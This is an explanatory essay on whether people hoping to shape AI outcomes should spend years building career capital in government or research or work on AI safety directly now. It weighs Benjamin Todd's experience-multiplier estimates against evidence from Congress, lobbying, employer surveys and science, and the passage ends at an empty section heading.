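# Career capital and influence over AI: when to build experience and when to act now

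## The argument and the terms it uses

People who want to influence how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turns out can work on it now, or they can first build the skills, position and contacts that would let them do more later. Suppose a new graduate has two job offers. One is a junior job in AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The other is an entry-level government job that could lead, after ten years, to a senior post where she helps decide how the state deals with AI. She could contribute immediately in the safety job, though probably not much. She might contribute far more in the senior post, unless AI has advanced so far by then that other people have already made the important decisions.

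80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches which careers do the most good, has advised people on choices of this kind since the early 2010s. It is named after the number of hours in a working life, which its article *Why read this guide?* calculates as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd published a rewritten edition of the organisation's book in May 2026 and stated both sides of the question in interviews around that time.

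### The gamble and the case against it

Todd gave the argument for waiting on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, in an episode recorded with the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, on 7 May 2026. His example is a student who has just started college. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do almost any job a person can do at a computer, arrives in 2029, the student may not have graduated and can do little about it. Todd says most people can help more if AI takes somewhat longer. Someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government can help "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more" than a fresh graduate. It could therefore be better for the student to "gamble on the medium-term scenario", in which AI systems take over AI research only in the early 2030s, and accept some chance of being ready too late.

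The student can think the short scenario is more likely than the medium one and still plan for the medium one, if she could achieve enough more in it to outweigh the lower odds. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much more she could achieve, and Todd's range for that is a guess he made in conversation, without data.

Todd also reports the opposing view that everyone should do whatever would be best if AGI were to arrive within a few years. On this view, short scenarios are the most dangerous because the world will have paid AGI the least attention and made the fewest preparations, so a person's work counts for more in them. If AI turns out slower, people can make new plans, and Todd remarks that they will probably not have burned too many bridges, depending on what they did in the meantime. Adjusting is harder in the other direction, since a person who is still in training when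 the important decisions are made cannot get those years back.

The opposing view relies on leverage, which means how much good a fixed amount of work does in a given scenario or period. (Qureshi, in her summary of the episode, instead uses the word for a person's own influence when she compares a graduate with a senior official.) One source of leverage is neglectedness, or how few people and resources a problem already has. The first people to work on a problem find the easiest useful things to do, so an extra person adds more when few others are working on it. In SuperDataScience's July 2026 podcast episode *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd estimated that around a thousand people do technical AI safety research, while between 100,000 and a million do work that speeds up AI capabilities. He estimated that the safety group was growing by 30 or 40% a year. At that rate,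 it would be 14 to 29 times its present size in ten years, when the graduate would become a senior official.

A post on the blog Multiplier adds that someone who plans for short timelines can target her work more precisely, because she probably knows which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether short timelines mean higher leverage, because with 20 more years the AI safety community would understand the problem better and have more resources, even if the field had become crowded.

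Todd takes roughly the average of the two positions. A person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage and neglectedness of AI work fall, so the best date to plan for is somewhat later than the short scenario. He thinks most people should not act as if only the next three years mattered, though he sees good reason for more urgency than ten years ago, when he and his colleagues expected AI to take much longer. He leans towards the medium scenario for younger people and the short one for people with established careers.

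### Career capital

The graduate who enters government is building what 80,000 Hours calls career capital. The term comes from Cal Newport's book *So Good They Can't Ignore You*. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, a chapter of the organisation's 2026 guide, uses it for anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later, and divides it into five parts:

- **Skills and knowledge.** What the person can actually do. For an official, this might include knowing how a department turns a proposal into a binding rule.
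- **Connections.** Future collaborators, mentors, influential people and links to new fields.
- **Credentials.** Degrees, but also past achievements, references and reputation: whatever shows an employer that the skills are real.
- **Character.** Integrity, judgement, humility and similar traits, which decide whether other people trust her and how she behaves when the stakes are high. Colleagues and incentives shape these traits, for better or worse.
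- **Runway.** How long she could live comfortably with no income. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, the equivalent chapter from 2023, recommends at least six months, and 12 to 18 months for anyone who wants the freedom to make a major career change.

Formal position is also part of career capital, although that list doesn't give it a separate heading. For the official, it may be the most valuable part, because a post can carry the authority to approve a budget or draft a regulation. Unlike her skills, that authority ends when she leaves the post.

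The alternative to building career capital is direct work, which aims to affect AI outcomes now. Todd's "10 times, 100 times" is an estimate of the experience multiplier, which is how many times more a person can achieve per year after building career capital than before.

A job can provide both direct impact and career capital, which complicates the comparison. The 2026 chapter from 80,000 Hours gives the example of a person who could join a non-profit now or first spend two years at the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. The detour makes sense only if it gets her a significantly more senior role at the non-profit; otherwise she has given up two years of impact for nothing. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison for the government official includes someone with ten years' experience in AI safety, as well as the new graduate in Todd's example. That much experience can lead to a senior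 position. Todd told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that people who moved into AI around 2016, when he published a short call to do so, now often hold senior positions in the main non-profits, safety research teams and governments. But they joined a very small field just before it grew, and people who tried and left are easy to forget, so later entrants cannot count on rising as fast.

### How 80,000 Hours compares jobs

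Career capital is one of five things that 80,000 Hours suggests comparing when a person has several options. Todd listed them in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview released on 26 May 2026. They are the impact of the job itself; the career capital it builds; personal fit (how good the person will be at the job compared with others); everything else that matters for job satisfaction and personal goals; and exploration value (what the job will teach the person about which careers suit them).

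According to 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework*, the first version of this framework, from July 2013, contained only impact and career capital. The organisation added personal fit and exploration value when it extended the framework from career paths in the abstract to individual decisions. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* treats fit as a multiplier on the impact of an average person in the job, so a graduate who would be half as good as the average official should expect to have half the impact. Judging by the questions in 80,000 Hours' *Framework worksheet*, exploration value is highest when an option might be very good, the person is highly uncertain whether it is, and she could find out quickly by trying it.

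How much weight to give career capital and exploration depends on how long a person has to use what she gains from them. Todd calls this the time horizon for acting, meaning the time between now and the years when her work could matter most. He distinguishes it from the date of AGI. For someone focused on AI, those years are probably the ones just before and after AGI arrives. But Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that if AI transforms society slowly, there could still be plenty to do 10 or 15 years afterwards. He suggests that everyone plan at least five or ten years ahead.

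Some preparation can be worthwhile even over a horizon that short. In the same interview, Todd estimated that a year of training that raises a person's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost year of work in roughly four or five years. The exact figure is five years after the training ends. Over a five-year horizon that includes the training year, the person works four years at 1.2 times their old output and produces 4.8 years' worth of work, slightly less than the 5 they would have produced by starting at once. The 80,000 Hours book chapter uses 30% in its version of the example, which gives 5.2 years' worth, which is more than 5.

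### Timelines and scenarios

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, notes that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. He argues that most people would be mistaken to respond by siding with either short or long timelines. A timeline should be a probability distribution over dates, and a career plan has to work reasonably well across the whole distribution.

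Forecasts also refer to different milestones. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) is reached when AI systems can do AI R&D without human researchers. Todd prefers to forecast automated AI R&D because it could start a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. He told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that each AI company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips, which would expand the research workforce about a thousandfold. A limited supply of chips would still slow their work, but he cites an estimate by the research organisation Forethought that five years of AI progress in one year is quite plausible.

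Todd plans around three scenarios, which he described on both podcasts in slightly different words.

| Scenario | When AI R&D becomes automatic | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One to four years from 2026, as people at the leading AI companies expect | A feedback loop could pack five years of progress into somewhere between three months and a year, with AGI around 2028 to 2030 |
| Medium | The early 2030s, because growth in computing power slows and other bottlenecks appear | Faster progress may depend on building many more chips, over 3 to 10 years, with very powerful AI by the end of the 2030s |
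| Long | After a plateau of perhaps several decades, because current methods run out and more computing power costs too much | Progress resumes with a new approach, or once economic growth can pay for enough computing power |

The boundaries between the scenarios are loose. The medium scenario can reasonably extend to the mid-2030s, and a plateau of just one decade counts as long for career planning. Todd considers the long scenario increasingly unlikely. The short one has prominent supporters, including Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at 60%.

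On these dates, the government official in the example would get the full tenfold or hundredfold gain late, even in the scenario she is betting on. A graduate who joins a ministry in late 2026 completes her tenth year in late 2036, several years after AI systems take over AI research in the medium scenario. The student who is starting college now would reach that point around 2040. The official's bet can still succeed if her influence grows well before the tenth year, or if important decisions continue long after AI research is automated, as Todd thinks they might in a slower transition.

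### The older advice

For much of its history, 80,000 Hours assumed that its readers had more time to build career capital. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that in what he called the conventional world, a person has perhaps 40 working years and can invest for 10 or 20 of them before reaping the benefit in her fifties. The 2023 guide from 80,000 Hours likewise said that most people have their greatest impact in middle age, and it made career capital the usual priority in the first couple of jobs. The guide warned that work might come too late if transformative AI arrived first, but said that a long training such as a PhD was often worth the delay anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) went further, saying that many readers were undervaluing career capital and that whether to do a PhD in machine learning did not depend much on a person's AI timelines.

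Longtermists, who hold that an action's effects over thousands or even millions of years matter most, had been having a related dispute. *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) distinguished "patient" longtermists, who doubt that the present is an especially influential time, from "urgent" ones, who expect the key moments within the next few decades. The graduate faces a similar question, but about ten years of her own life rather than centuries.

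The 2026 chapter from 80,000 Hours gives more weight to urgency than its predecessor. It warns equally against failing to invest in oneself and against waiting too long, and says that anyone who expects AI to change everything within five years should delay only for a much larger benefit. Even on that timeline, it argues for preparation, because the most consequential moments will probably come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties, and people should aim to be in the best possible position just before them.

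### Four quantities

Whether the graduate should take the government job depends on how much her influence would grow, how likely she is to achieve that growth, how likely the important decisions are to be made before she is ready, and how much more a year of work is worth now than later. Suppose, for illustration, that a senior official achieves ten times as much per year as a new graduate, that one entrant in five becomes a senior official while the others achieve nothing, and that the chance of being ready in time is one half. A later year of work is then worth 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 year of junior work in expectation, so acting now is better if the same work is worth any more when done early. If the senior official instead achieves 100 times as much, a later year is worth 10 years of junior work, and acting now is better only if early work is worth more than ten times as much as later work.

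## What ten years of experience adds to a person's influence

In the illustration above, the choice depended on whether a senior official achieves ten times or a hundred times as much per year as a new graduate. Both figures are Todd's guesses from the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Influence over AI is hard to measure directly, but researchers have measured how output, revenue and perceived value change with experience in legislatures, lobbying, non-profits and science. Their results help show which figure is more plausible.

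### Growth rates

If a person's influence grows by the same percentage every year and multiplies by M over n years, its annual growth rate is M^(1/n) − 1. Over ten years, a tenfold gain requires growth of about 26% a year, and a hundredfold gain requires about 58%.

| Gain over ten years | Growth per year | Time to double | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 10 years | 1.4 times |
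| 3 times | 12% | 6.3 years | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | 17% | 4.3 years | 2.2 times |
| 10 times | 26% | 3 years | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 58% | 1.5 years | 10 times |

To reach Todd's lower figure in a decade, the official has to double her influence every three years, and to reach the higher one, every eighteen months. Todd expects growth to slow, remarking that people with established careers find it harder to add to their career capital.

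Steady growth is also a simplification. In a ministry, influence tends to rise in steps, with promotions. If the official's influence grew steadily to ten times its starting level over ten years, she would have 6.3 times her starting influence after eight years. If most of the gain came with a promotion in year nine, she might have only twice her starting influence after the first eight.

### How each kind of career capital works

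Skill raises the quality of each piece of work. A new official might spend a month drafting a rule that makes AI companies report accidents before learning from the department's lawyers that the department has no power to issue it. An experienced official would have checked that on the first day. MATS Research, part of a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't understand which agencies exist, what regulatory mechanisms are available or how governments actually make policy. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so people have to pick it up by working in or near government. In researchers, the interviewees most valued "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance.

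A senior position gives a person authority over budgets, staff and decisions. The head of a unit can choose which of her twenty staff work on AI, which contractors get money and which draft goes to the minister. Her influence is smaller than the unit's whole output, because someone else would have run the unit if she hadn't. If she controls $50 million and achieves 10% more with it than the next-best candidate would have, she adds the equivalent of $5 million, which a junior official could hardly match by working harder.

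Contacts provide information and access. A good memo achieves nothing if it arrives a week after the minister has decided. An official with a friend in the minister's office is more likely to hear that a decision is coming in time to influence it. She may also learn which objection worries the minister most and address it in her memo.

People will act on advice from someone with a good reputation without checking all of it. A minister with ten minutes can't test a technical claim about AI, so she goes by whether the official advising her has been right before. AI safety organisations hire in a similar way. The people MATS Research interviewed said they learn more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A researcher with a good reputation can therefore help decide who enters the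 field by recommending candidates.

Savings let a person resign or accept a badly paid job when that would do more good, but they don't make a year of work more effective.

### When the gains multiply

Suppose that after ten years the official's advice is twice as good, she can put it to three times as many of the people who matter, and they are twice as likely to follow it because she now has formal authority. Her influence has then grown 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 times. The gains multiply because every extra person she reaches hears the better advice and is more likely to act on it. The best reason to take a tenfold gain seriously is that it can come from three gains that are each unremarkable. Doubling over ten years takes 7% growth a year and tripling takes 12%, but the three together amount to 28% a year.

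If one factor in a person's influence is close to zero, the others hardly matter. For example, an expert has little influence over a decision if no decision-maker will meet her, however good her advice is.

The gains don't always multiply. If the official can reach three times as many people only because of her new post, her access and authority partly overlap, and counting both in full exaggerates the total. If they overlapped completely, the gain would be 2 × 3 = 6 times. A second friend in the same minister's office also adds much less than the first.

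Other gains come from separate activities, so they add instead of multiplying. A senior researcher may write better papers and also train students, but the students don't make her papers better. If three separate activities added gains of one, two and one times her original influence, she would end up with 5 times as much, compared with 12 times if the gains multiplied. Time is also limited, so someone who spends half the week in management meetings has only the other half for the work they became skilled at.

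### Seniority and rank in Congress

Outsiders can see little of what civil servants do, but the US Congress records what happens to every bill. Volden and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate*, used those records to score the members of both chambers from 1973 to 2015. For each two-year Congress, they counted the bills a member sponsored and how far each one got, from introduction to becoming law. They gave an important bill twice the weight of an ordinary one and ten times the weight of a commemorative one, such as a bill to name a post office. They set the average score in each chamber to 1 and used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a member adds to the score when the others stay the same.

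In the House of Representatives, rank mattered far more than years of service. Chairing a committee added 3.12 points to a member's score, over three times the average member's score, and chairing a subcommittee added 0.76. In the Senate, where individual members have more freedom to act, chairing a committee added 1.09 points and chairing a subcommittee added 0.18. By the same estimates, a member who has served ten years scores about 0.33 points more than a member in their first two years in the House, and about 0.57 more in the Senate.

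How large a multiple this is depends on the newcomer's starting score. The best first-term senators often scored well below the average. Mitch McConnell had the highest score among his party's newcomers in 1985–86, with 0.20, and Barack Obama had the highest among his in 2005–06, with 0.65. The table assumes a starting score of 0.5 in both chambers.

| After ten years | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
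| Ordinary member | 1.7 times the starting score | 2.1 times |
| Subcommittee chair | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Committee chair | 7.9 times | 4.3 times |

Ten years in the House less than doubles a member's score without a committee chair, but raises it to almost eight times its starting level with one. For a newcomer who already scored 1, the chair would bring a 4.5-fold gain.

Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, in *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, found that chairs and longer-serving members are also more effective in state legislatures. Part of the difference may be that good lawmakers are more likely to become chairs. Being chair may also make it easier for a member to move her own bills, whatever her skill. To avoid mistaking that advantage for ability, LegBranch's *If we want to improve lawmaking* calculated a "Chair Boost", the rise in a member's score just from becoming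 a committee chair. For someone choosing a career, whether skill or the post moves the bills makes little difference as long as she gets the post, but it matters a great deal if she loses it, because she also loses any advantage that came from being chair.

The scores also miss some kinds of influence. Volden and Wiseman note that senators such as Tom Coburn and Paul Wellstone scored poorly despite their great influence because they often used it to block bills. Majority party leaders in the Senate score no higher than other members with similar characteristics, even though most people would say they have power. The true gain from seniority could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

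The same data show that little of a legislator's effectiveness carries over to a new institution. Among senators who had previously served in the House, each additional point in their average House score was associated with only 0.14 more points in the Senate. An official who plans to spend ten years in one institution and then move to another can expect to lose much of the effectiveness she gained in the first.

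### The value of one contact

Position, contacts and skill usually grow together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) isolates the effect of contacts by measuring how the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress changed when that member left office. When a senator leaves, the lobbyist loses a contact in office, but her skill and experience stay the same.

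The data cover 1998 to 2008 in six-month periods. In that time, 88 of the lobbyists saw a senator they had worked for leave office, and 145 saw a House member they had worked for do so. The researchers compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure with that of other former staff whose old bosses, from the same party and chamber, stayed in office.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former staffer. Their revenue hadn't been falling beforehand, but it dropped within six months of the departure and was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss depended on how powerful the politician was. It was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee, which both deal with the budget. Lobbyists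 who had worked for a House member on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35%. The researchers detected no effect when the politician had sat on none of the most powerful committees.

A 24% loss means that the connection to a serving senator had multiplied the lobbyist's revenue by about 1.3. That is a large effect for one relationship, and it excludes her other contacts in Congress. But she kept three-quarters of her revenue without the senator, so clients were mostly paying for something other than that connection.

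Former congressional staff also brought in more revenue than lobbyists who had never worked for the federal government, about $350,000 a year compared with $170,000 when each contract is divided equally among the people who worked on it. This roughly twofold difference includes skill, contacts and any difference in ability that existed before they went into government. These figures suggest that an adviser with good contacts but no power to make decisions gains a factor of two or three in influence. However, revenue is an imperfect measure of influence, because a client may pay for access that changes no law.

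Contacts become less useful when they leave office. An official who spends ten years becoming one minister's trusted adviser could lose much of her influence in one election. Knowing people in several parties and departments reduces that risk.

### What employers would give up for senior staff

Surveys of employers come closer to measuring the kind of influence Todd has in mind. Several have covered organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of these organisations work on AI safety, but many don't.

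Thirty-seven people, most of them leaders of such organisations, answered at least some of the questions in 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey*. One question asked how much money they would need to make up for a typical recent hire stopping work for three years. The typical senior jobs were chief executive and director of research or operations, while typical junior jobs included research assistant, events organiser and web developer. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked different questions of 25 people at a meeting of leaders in the movement.

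| Survey and question | Junior | Senior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017: losing a recent hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $1 million | 4.0 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018: the same question (median) | $450,000 | $3 million | 6.7 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024: leaving the job unfilled (mean) | $272,000 | $1.45 million | 5.3 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024: hiring the second-best candidate instead of the best (mean) | $89,000 | $455,000 | 5.1 |
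| Rethink Priorities, 2024: a similar person joining the movement (mean) | $2.0 million | $7.3 million | 3.6 |

The dollar amounts deserve little trust. Respondents answered quickly, perhaps with the previous year's results in mind, and 80,000 Hours advised readers not to change their views much based on the answers. In 2024, some participants found the questions too difficult, and answers to a single question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019) lists four possible reasons why the earlier amounts were so high: the estimates may be wrong, hires may differ greatly in what they add, the organisations may find it easy to raise money, and keeping someone saves the trouble of finding a replacement.

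The ratios are more useful, because some of these errors cancel out. If an organisation cares little about an extra dollar because it can easily raise more, it will give a high figure for junior and senior staff alike. Replacement costs cancel less fully, since directors are usually harder to replace than research assistants. Still, the ratios were between about four and seven in surveys six or seven years apart, even though the questions changed. Rethink Priorities also calculated the ratio for each respondent and found medians of four to five.

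If ten years separated the two groups, a fivefold difference would require growth of 17% a year, but the surveys don't give the actual number of years. They also compare different people, and many research assistants would never become good directors. Much of the difference may therefore reflect who gets promoted, and a randomly chosen junior employee should expect a smaller gain from another ten years.

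More recent evidence suggests that people can become useful long before their tenth year. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and a colleague heard from 38 leaders of organisations working to make AGI go well. They concluded that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty to begin having an impact in policy work. Several respondents thought that a short course or fellowship could teach talented people enough about AI for most jobs outside technical research. The managers interviewed for BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently, but would accept a few impressive projects as proof instead of years of employment.

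According to the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), only 6% of 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations in June 2026 were open to people at the start of their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The people MATS Research interviewed said organisations want senior staff so badly because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors properly, which limits how many juniors an organisation can use. If hiring one more senior researcher allows an organisation to employ four more juniors, some of the juniors' work counts as her influence too.

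These findings are consistent if the first few years turn someone who is hard to employ into a useful employee, and the later years prepare her to direct others. In policy, this weakens the case for a full decade of preparation. A person who leaves government after three years may already have most of what an AI policy organisation wants, though she won't have a senior official's authority.

### Why pay may understate influence

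Few employees earn ten times their starting salary after a decade. In most occupations, wages rise fastest in the early years and then level off. If pay rose in proportion to influence, Todd's figures would be wrong for nearly everyone.

There are good reasons to think that pay doesn't reflect the full value of experience, at least in this kind of work. A company can pay a saleswoman a share of what she sells, but a government can't pay an official a share of the benefits when a good rule prevents an accident. Public employers also set pay by grade, which keeps senior salaries fairly close to junior ones, and people who care about a non-profit's purpose often accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Rethink Priorities thought that senior staff at many effective altruism organisations probably earn less than four or five times as much as junior staff, although leaders value them about four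 or five times as much.

Low public salaries hide how valuable a congressional aide's contacts are, but lobbying pay gives some indication. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite a 2005 report that the best-connected aides could start at about $300,000 a year when they moved into lobbying. They presumably had the same contacts on their last day in Congress, when they earned much less.

Pay can also overstate a person's influence. Some employers raise pay automatically with length of service, and a high salary may reflect how badly a rival company wants someone, even if hiring them would not affect how AI turns out. Pay is therefore a better guide to skills that many employers can use, such as software engineering, than to the authority that comes with a particular post.

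Founding an organisation avoids part of this problem, because the success of the whole organisation is visible. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2020) found in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* that the founders of the fastest-growing new companies in the United States were typically middle-aged, and that founders who had already worked in the industry were more likely to succeed. This supports some preparation before starting an AI safety organisation, although a non-profit founder needs funders and staff more than customers.

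### Research is different

The clearest evidence against a large experience multiplier comes from science. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra et al., 2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper falls at random in the sequence of their papers. If a scientist publishes 50 papers, each one, from the first to the last, has a 2% chance of being the most cited. That would be very surprising if ten years of experience made each paper several times better.

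The finding is about the order of papers, not the passage of time. If the scientist published 10 of her 50 papers in her first decade and 40 in her second, there's an 80% chance that the best one came in the second. A year in the second decade was four times as likely to produce it, but only because she published four times as much. Senior scientists often publish more because they have students, funding and collaborators, so their position helps them even if their individual papers get no better.

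Citations are also a poor measure of some useful work. A test that shows a company its model is unsafe could prevent a disaster but receive few citations. The result also compares each scientist's papers only with that scientist's other papers, so there could still be large and lasting differences between scientists.

For a young AI safety researcher, the finding is still a good reason to start publishing now. She may write her best paper in her second year, and waiting for more credentials would only reduce the number of papers she writes. The people MATS Research interviewed emphasized research taste, which suggests that experience does help, but mainly for someone who chooses a group's direction. If a senior researcher does twice as much useful work herself as a beginner, and makes each of five juniors 50% more productive, she achieves 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5 times as much as a beginner, and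 more than half of that comes from supervision.

A newcomer can do much less alone in government than in research. A first-year official can't issue a rule that her superiors oppose, however good it is, while a first-year researcher can publish a result that her superiors doubt. The 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours gives weak evidence that senior government posts also have a higher ceiling on influence. Respondents estimated how much Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders in the effective altruism movement, should pay to add a person able to get a given job. For a senior security job in the US government dealing with AI, the median answer was $2.5 million, the same as for technical AI safety research at a leading organisation. But the mean was $11.8 million for the government job and $3.3 million for research, because a few respondents thought the official could be worth vastly more.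 This evidence is limited to the opinions of the 18 people who answered.

### Tenfold or threefold?

It seems reasonable to guess that ten years of experience multiplies a person's influence by two or three if they work mostly alone, in research, engineering, writing or advice. Better judgement and more contacts help, but their output is still limited by the hours they can work, and a talented beginner can sometimes do as well. For someone who leads a research team or runs an organisation, the multiple could be perhaps four to seven, roughly the range in the employer surveys.

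A tenfold gain is plausible for someone who obtains real authority over large budgets, regulations or appointments. House committee chairs come close to it on a measure that leaves out part of their influence, and a senior official may combine such authority with better judgement and wider access. An official who spends ten years in a ministry without reaching such a post probably gains only a factor of two or three, like advisers and ordinary members of Congress. The chance of reaching such a post therefore matters as much as the influence it adds.

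None of this evidence suggests that a typical successful career increases a person's influence by anything near a hundredfold. A gain that large would require something like twice the skill, five times the access and ten times the authority, with no overlap between them. A few people may achieve it, such as the official who writes the first binding rules for advanced AI. The ratio can also reach 100 if a new official starts with almost no influence, because even a modest post would then be a large relative gain.

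The graduate should compare the senior government post with a junior job in AI safety, as well as with her own first year in government. In her first year in the safety job, she might achieve three times as much as a new official would. If a senior official achieves ten times as much as a new one, she would achieve only 3.3 times as much in the senior post as she could have achieved immediately in the safety job.

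## How likely the investment is to end in an influential position

Comparing a new graduate with a senior official leaves out the people who joined a ministry with the same plan and never became senior. The graduate can choose to join but can't be sure of being senior in ten years, so she needs to know how much influence people gain on average, counting everyone who joins with this plan.

### The expected multiplier

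That average is the expected multiplier. If one outcome has probability p₁ and multiplies her influence by m₁, another has probability p₂ and multiplies it by m₂, and so on, the expected multiplier is p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …, where the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 100 graduates join a government. After ten years, 5 of them have 100 times the influence they started with, 25 have 10 times and 70 have 3 times.

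| Outcome after ten years | Probability | Multiplier | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional post | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |
| Senior post | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 70% | 3 | 2.1 |
| Expected multiplier | | | 9.6 |

The result is close to Todd's lower figure of ten, even though most of these graduates gain only threefold. The five most successful people account for 52% of the result.

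The answer therefore depends on a rare outcome that is very hard to estimate. If only one graduate in 100 gets an exceptional post, instead of five, and the other four get a threefold gain, the expected multiplier falls to 5.7. If five still get such a post but it brings only a twentyfold gain, the expected multiplier falls to 5.6. The evidence from Congress and employers suggests smaller gains at every level. With the original probabilities and multipliers of 10, 5 and 2, the expected multiplier is about 3.2.

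People can't reliably estimate their chance of reaching an influential position by looking at other people's careers. If the true chance of reaching an exceptional post is 5%, someone who knows how the careers of 20 former entrants turned out still has a 36% chance of knowing nobody who reached one.

A graduate who cares more about how AI turns out than about her own record has good reason to judge a risky career path by its average result. If 100 people take the same gamble and five succeed, it makes little difference to the world which five. This reasoning fails if they are all competing for the same posts. If the government has only five such jobs, one more candidate doesn't create a sixth, and she adds something only if she would do the job better than the person she displaces.

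### What lowers the odds

Senior posts are scarce. If an organisation stays the same size and promotes only from within, the share of entrants who reach a given level equals the number of vacancies at that level each year divided by the number of people who join each year. Suppose a department takes on 25 graduates a year and has five directors, who each stay for five years. One director's post opens up each year, so one entrant in 25, or 4%, eventually becomes a director. Perhaps only one of the five directors deals with AI.

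A change of government can also undo years of progress. In the United States, a new president replaces the political appointees at the top of each agency, and career officials who keep their jobs may get superiors with no interest in AI safety. A new administration sometimes closes a whole team. In March 2025, the Trump administration closed 18F, a federal software team that began in 2014.

Burnout is a particular danger for someone whose reward is ten years away. She may work long hours in jobs she doesn't much care about because she expects them to lead to an influential position, and exhaust herself before she reaches it. Others leave for better offers. AI companies value officials who understand AI, and can pay them far more than a ministry can.

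She may also stay in government and lose sight of why she went there. People in effective altruism call changes in a person's values over time "value drift", and early policy jobs make it easier. *Your goal isn't really to get a job* advises people new to policy to earn trust by doing excellent work first, even if that means working on assigned topics instead of the ones they prefer. That is probably good advice, but someone who spends five years on her department's priorities may come to share them. The change isn't always a loss, since she may have learned that her original plan was bad.

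These risks compound. Suppose the graduate has an 80% chance of staying committed for ten years, a 30% chance of reaching a senior grade if she stays, a 50% chance that her senior post deals with AI, and a 60% chance that the government then wants to act on it. The chance that all four go well is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 7%. That estimate is too low if she has other routes to influence. For example, if her minister isn't interested in AI, she could take her knowledge to a think tank or a parliamentary committee.

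### How many people stay committed

The most relevant figures on commitment come from effective altruism. They cover small groups, and most of the people in them didn't work on AI.

| Group | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people giving about half their income, or doing something equivalent | 5 years | 7 fell below that level, but only about 2 dropped out altogether |
| 22 people giving about 10% of their income, or doing something equivalent | 5 years | 14 fell below that level |
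| 17 early staff and volunteers at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 9 years | 3 dropped out and 2 became less involved |
| 69 people at the Centre's 2014 weekend retreat | 6 years | About 10 dropped out |
| The 24 speakers at that retreat | 6 years | 1 dropped out |
| About 1,500 people who answered the movement's 2014 survey | 4 years | About 40% seem to have left, judging by the 2018 survey |

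For the Centre's staff and the retreat, dropping out means both leaving the movement and giving up the kinds of work it considers most valuable. The retreat provides better evidence than most of the other groups because its organisers kept a list of attendees, so nobody who left could be forgotten. Pooling the groups of known size gives an average five-year drop-out rate of about 23%, but the 90% interval runs from 5% to 41%.

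The differences between the groups are more useful to the graduate than the average. Only one of the 24 retreat speakers dropped out in six years, compared with a fifth of the other guests. Most of the speakers worked at organisations connected with the movement, where their friends and colleagues shared their aims. An official in an ordinary ministry has fewer people around her who share her aims, so her risk of dropping out is probably closer to that of the other guests, or higher.

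People also seem to leave mostly in the early years. If 20% leave in the first five years and 12% of the rest leave in the next five, 70% remain after ten. If an exceptionally committed group loses 10% and then 7%, 84% remain. If people leave all three groups in the earlier example at the same rate and achieve nothing further, the expected multiplier falls from 9.6 to 6.8 in the first case and 8.0 in the second.

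Even these figures may be too optimistic. They stop in 2020, when most members of the movement were under 35 and many had yet to start a family. They also predate the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. But AI safety has since become a much more ordinary career, with more jobs and better salaries, which should make it easier to stay.

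People who do direct work drop out too, but they have achieved something by then. Someone with a 3.5% chance of leaving each year has a 70% chance of still being there after ten years. If she does direct work from the start, she completes an average of 8.6 of those ten years, losing 14% of the decade's work. If she spends the decade preparing instead, she loses an average of 30% of the work she was preparing for.

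### Joining a young field early

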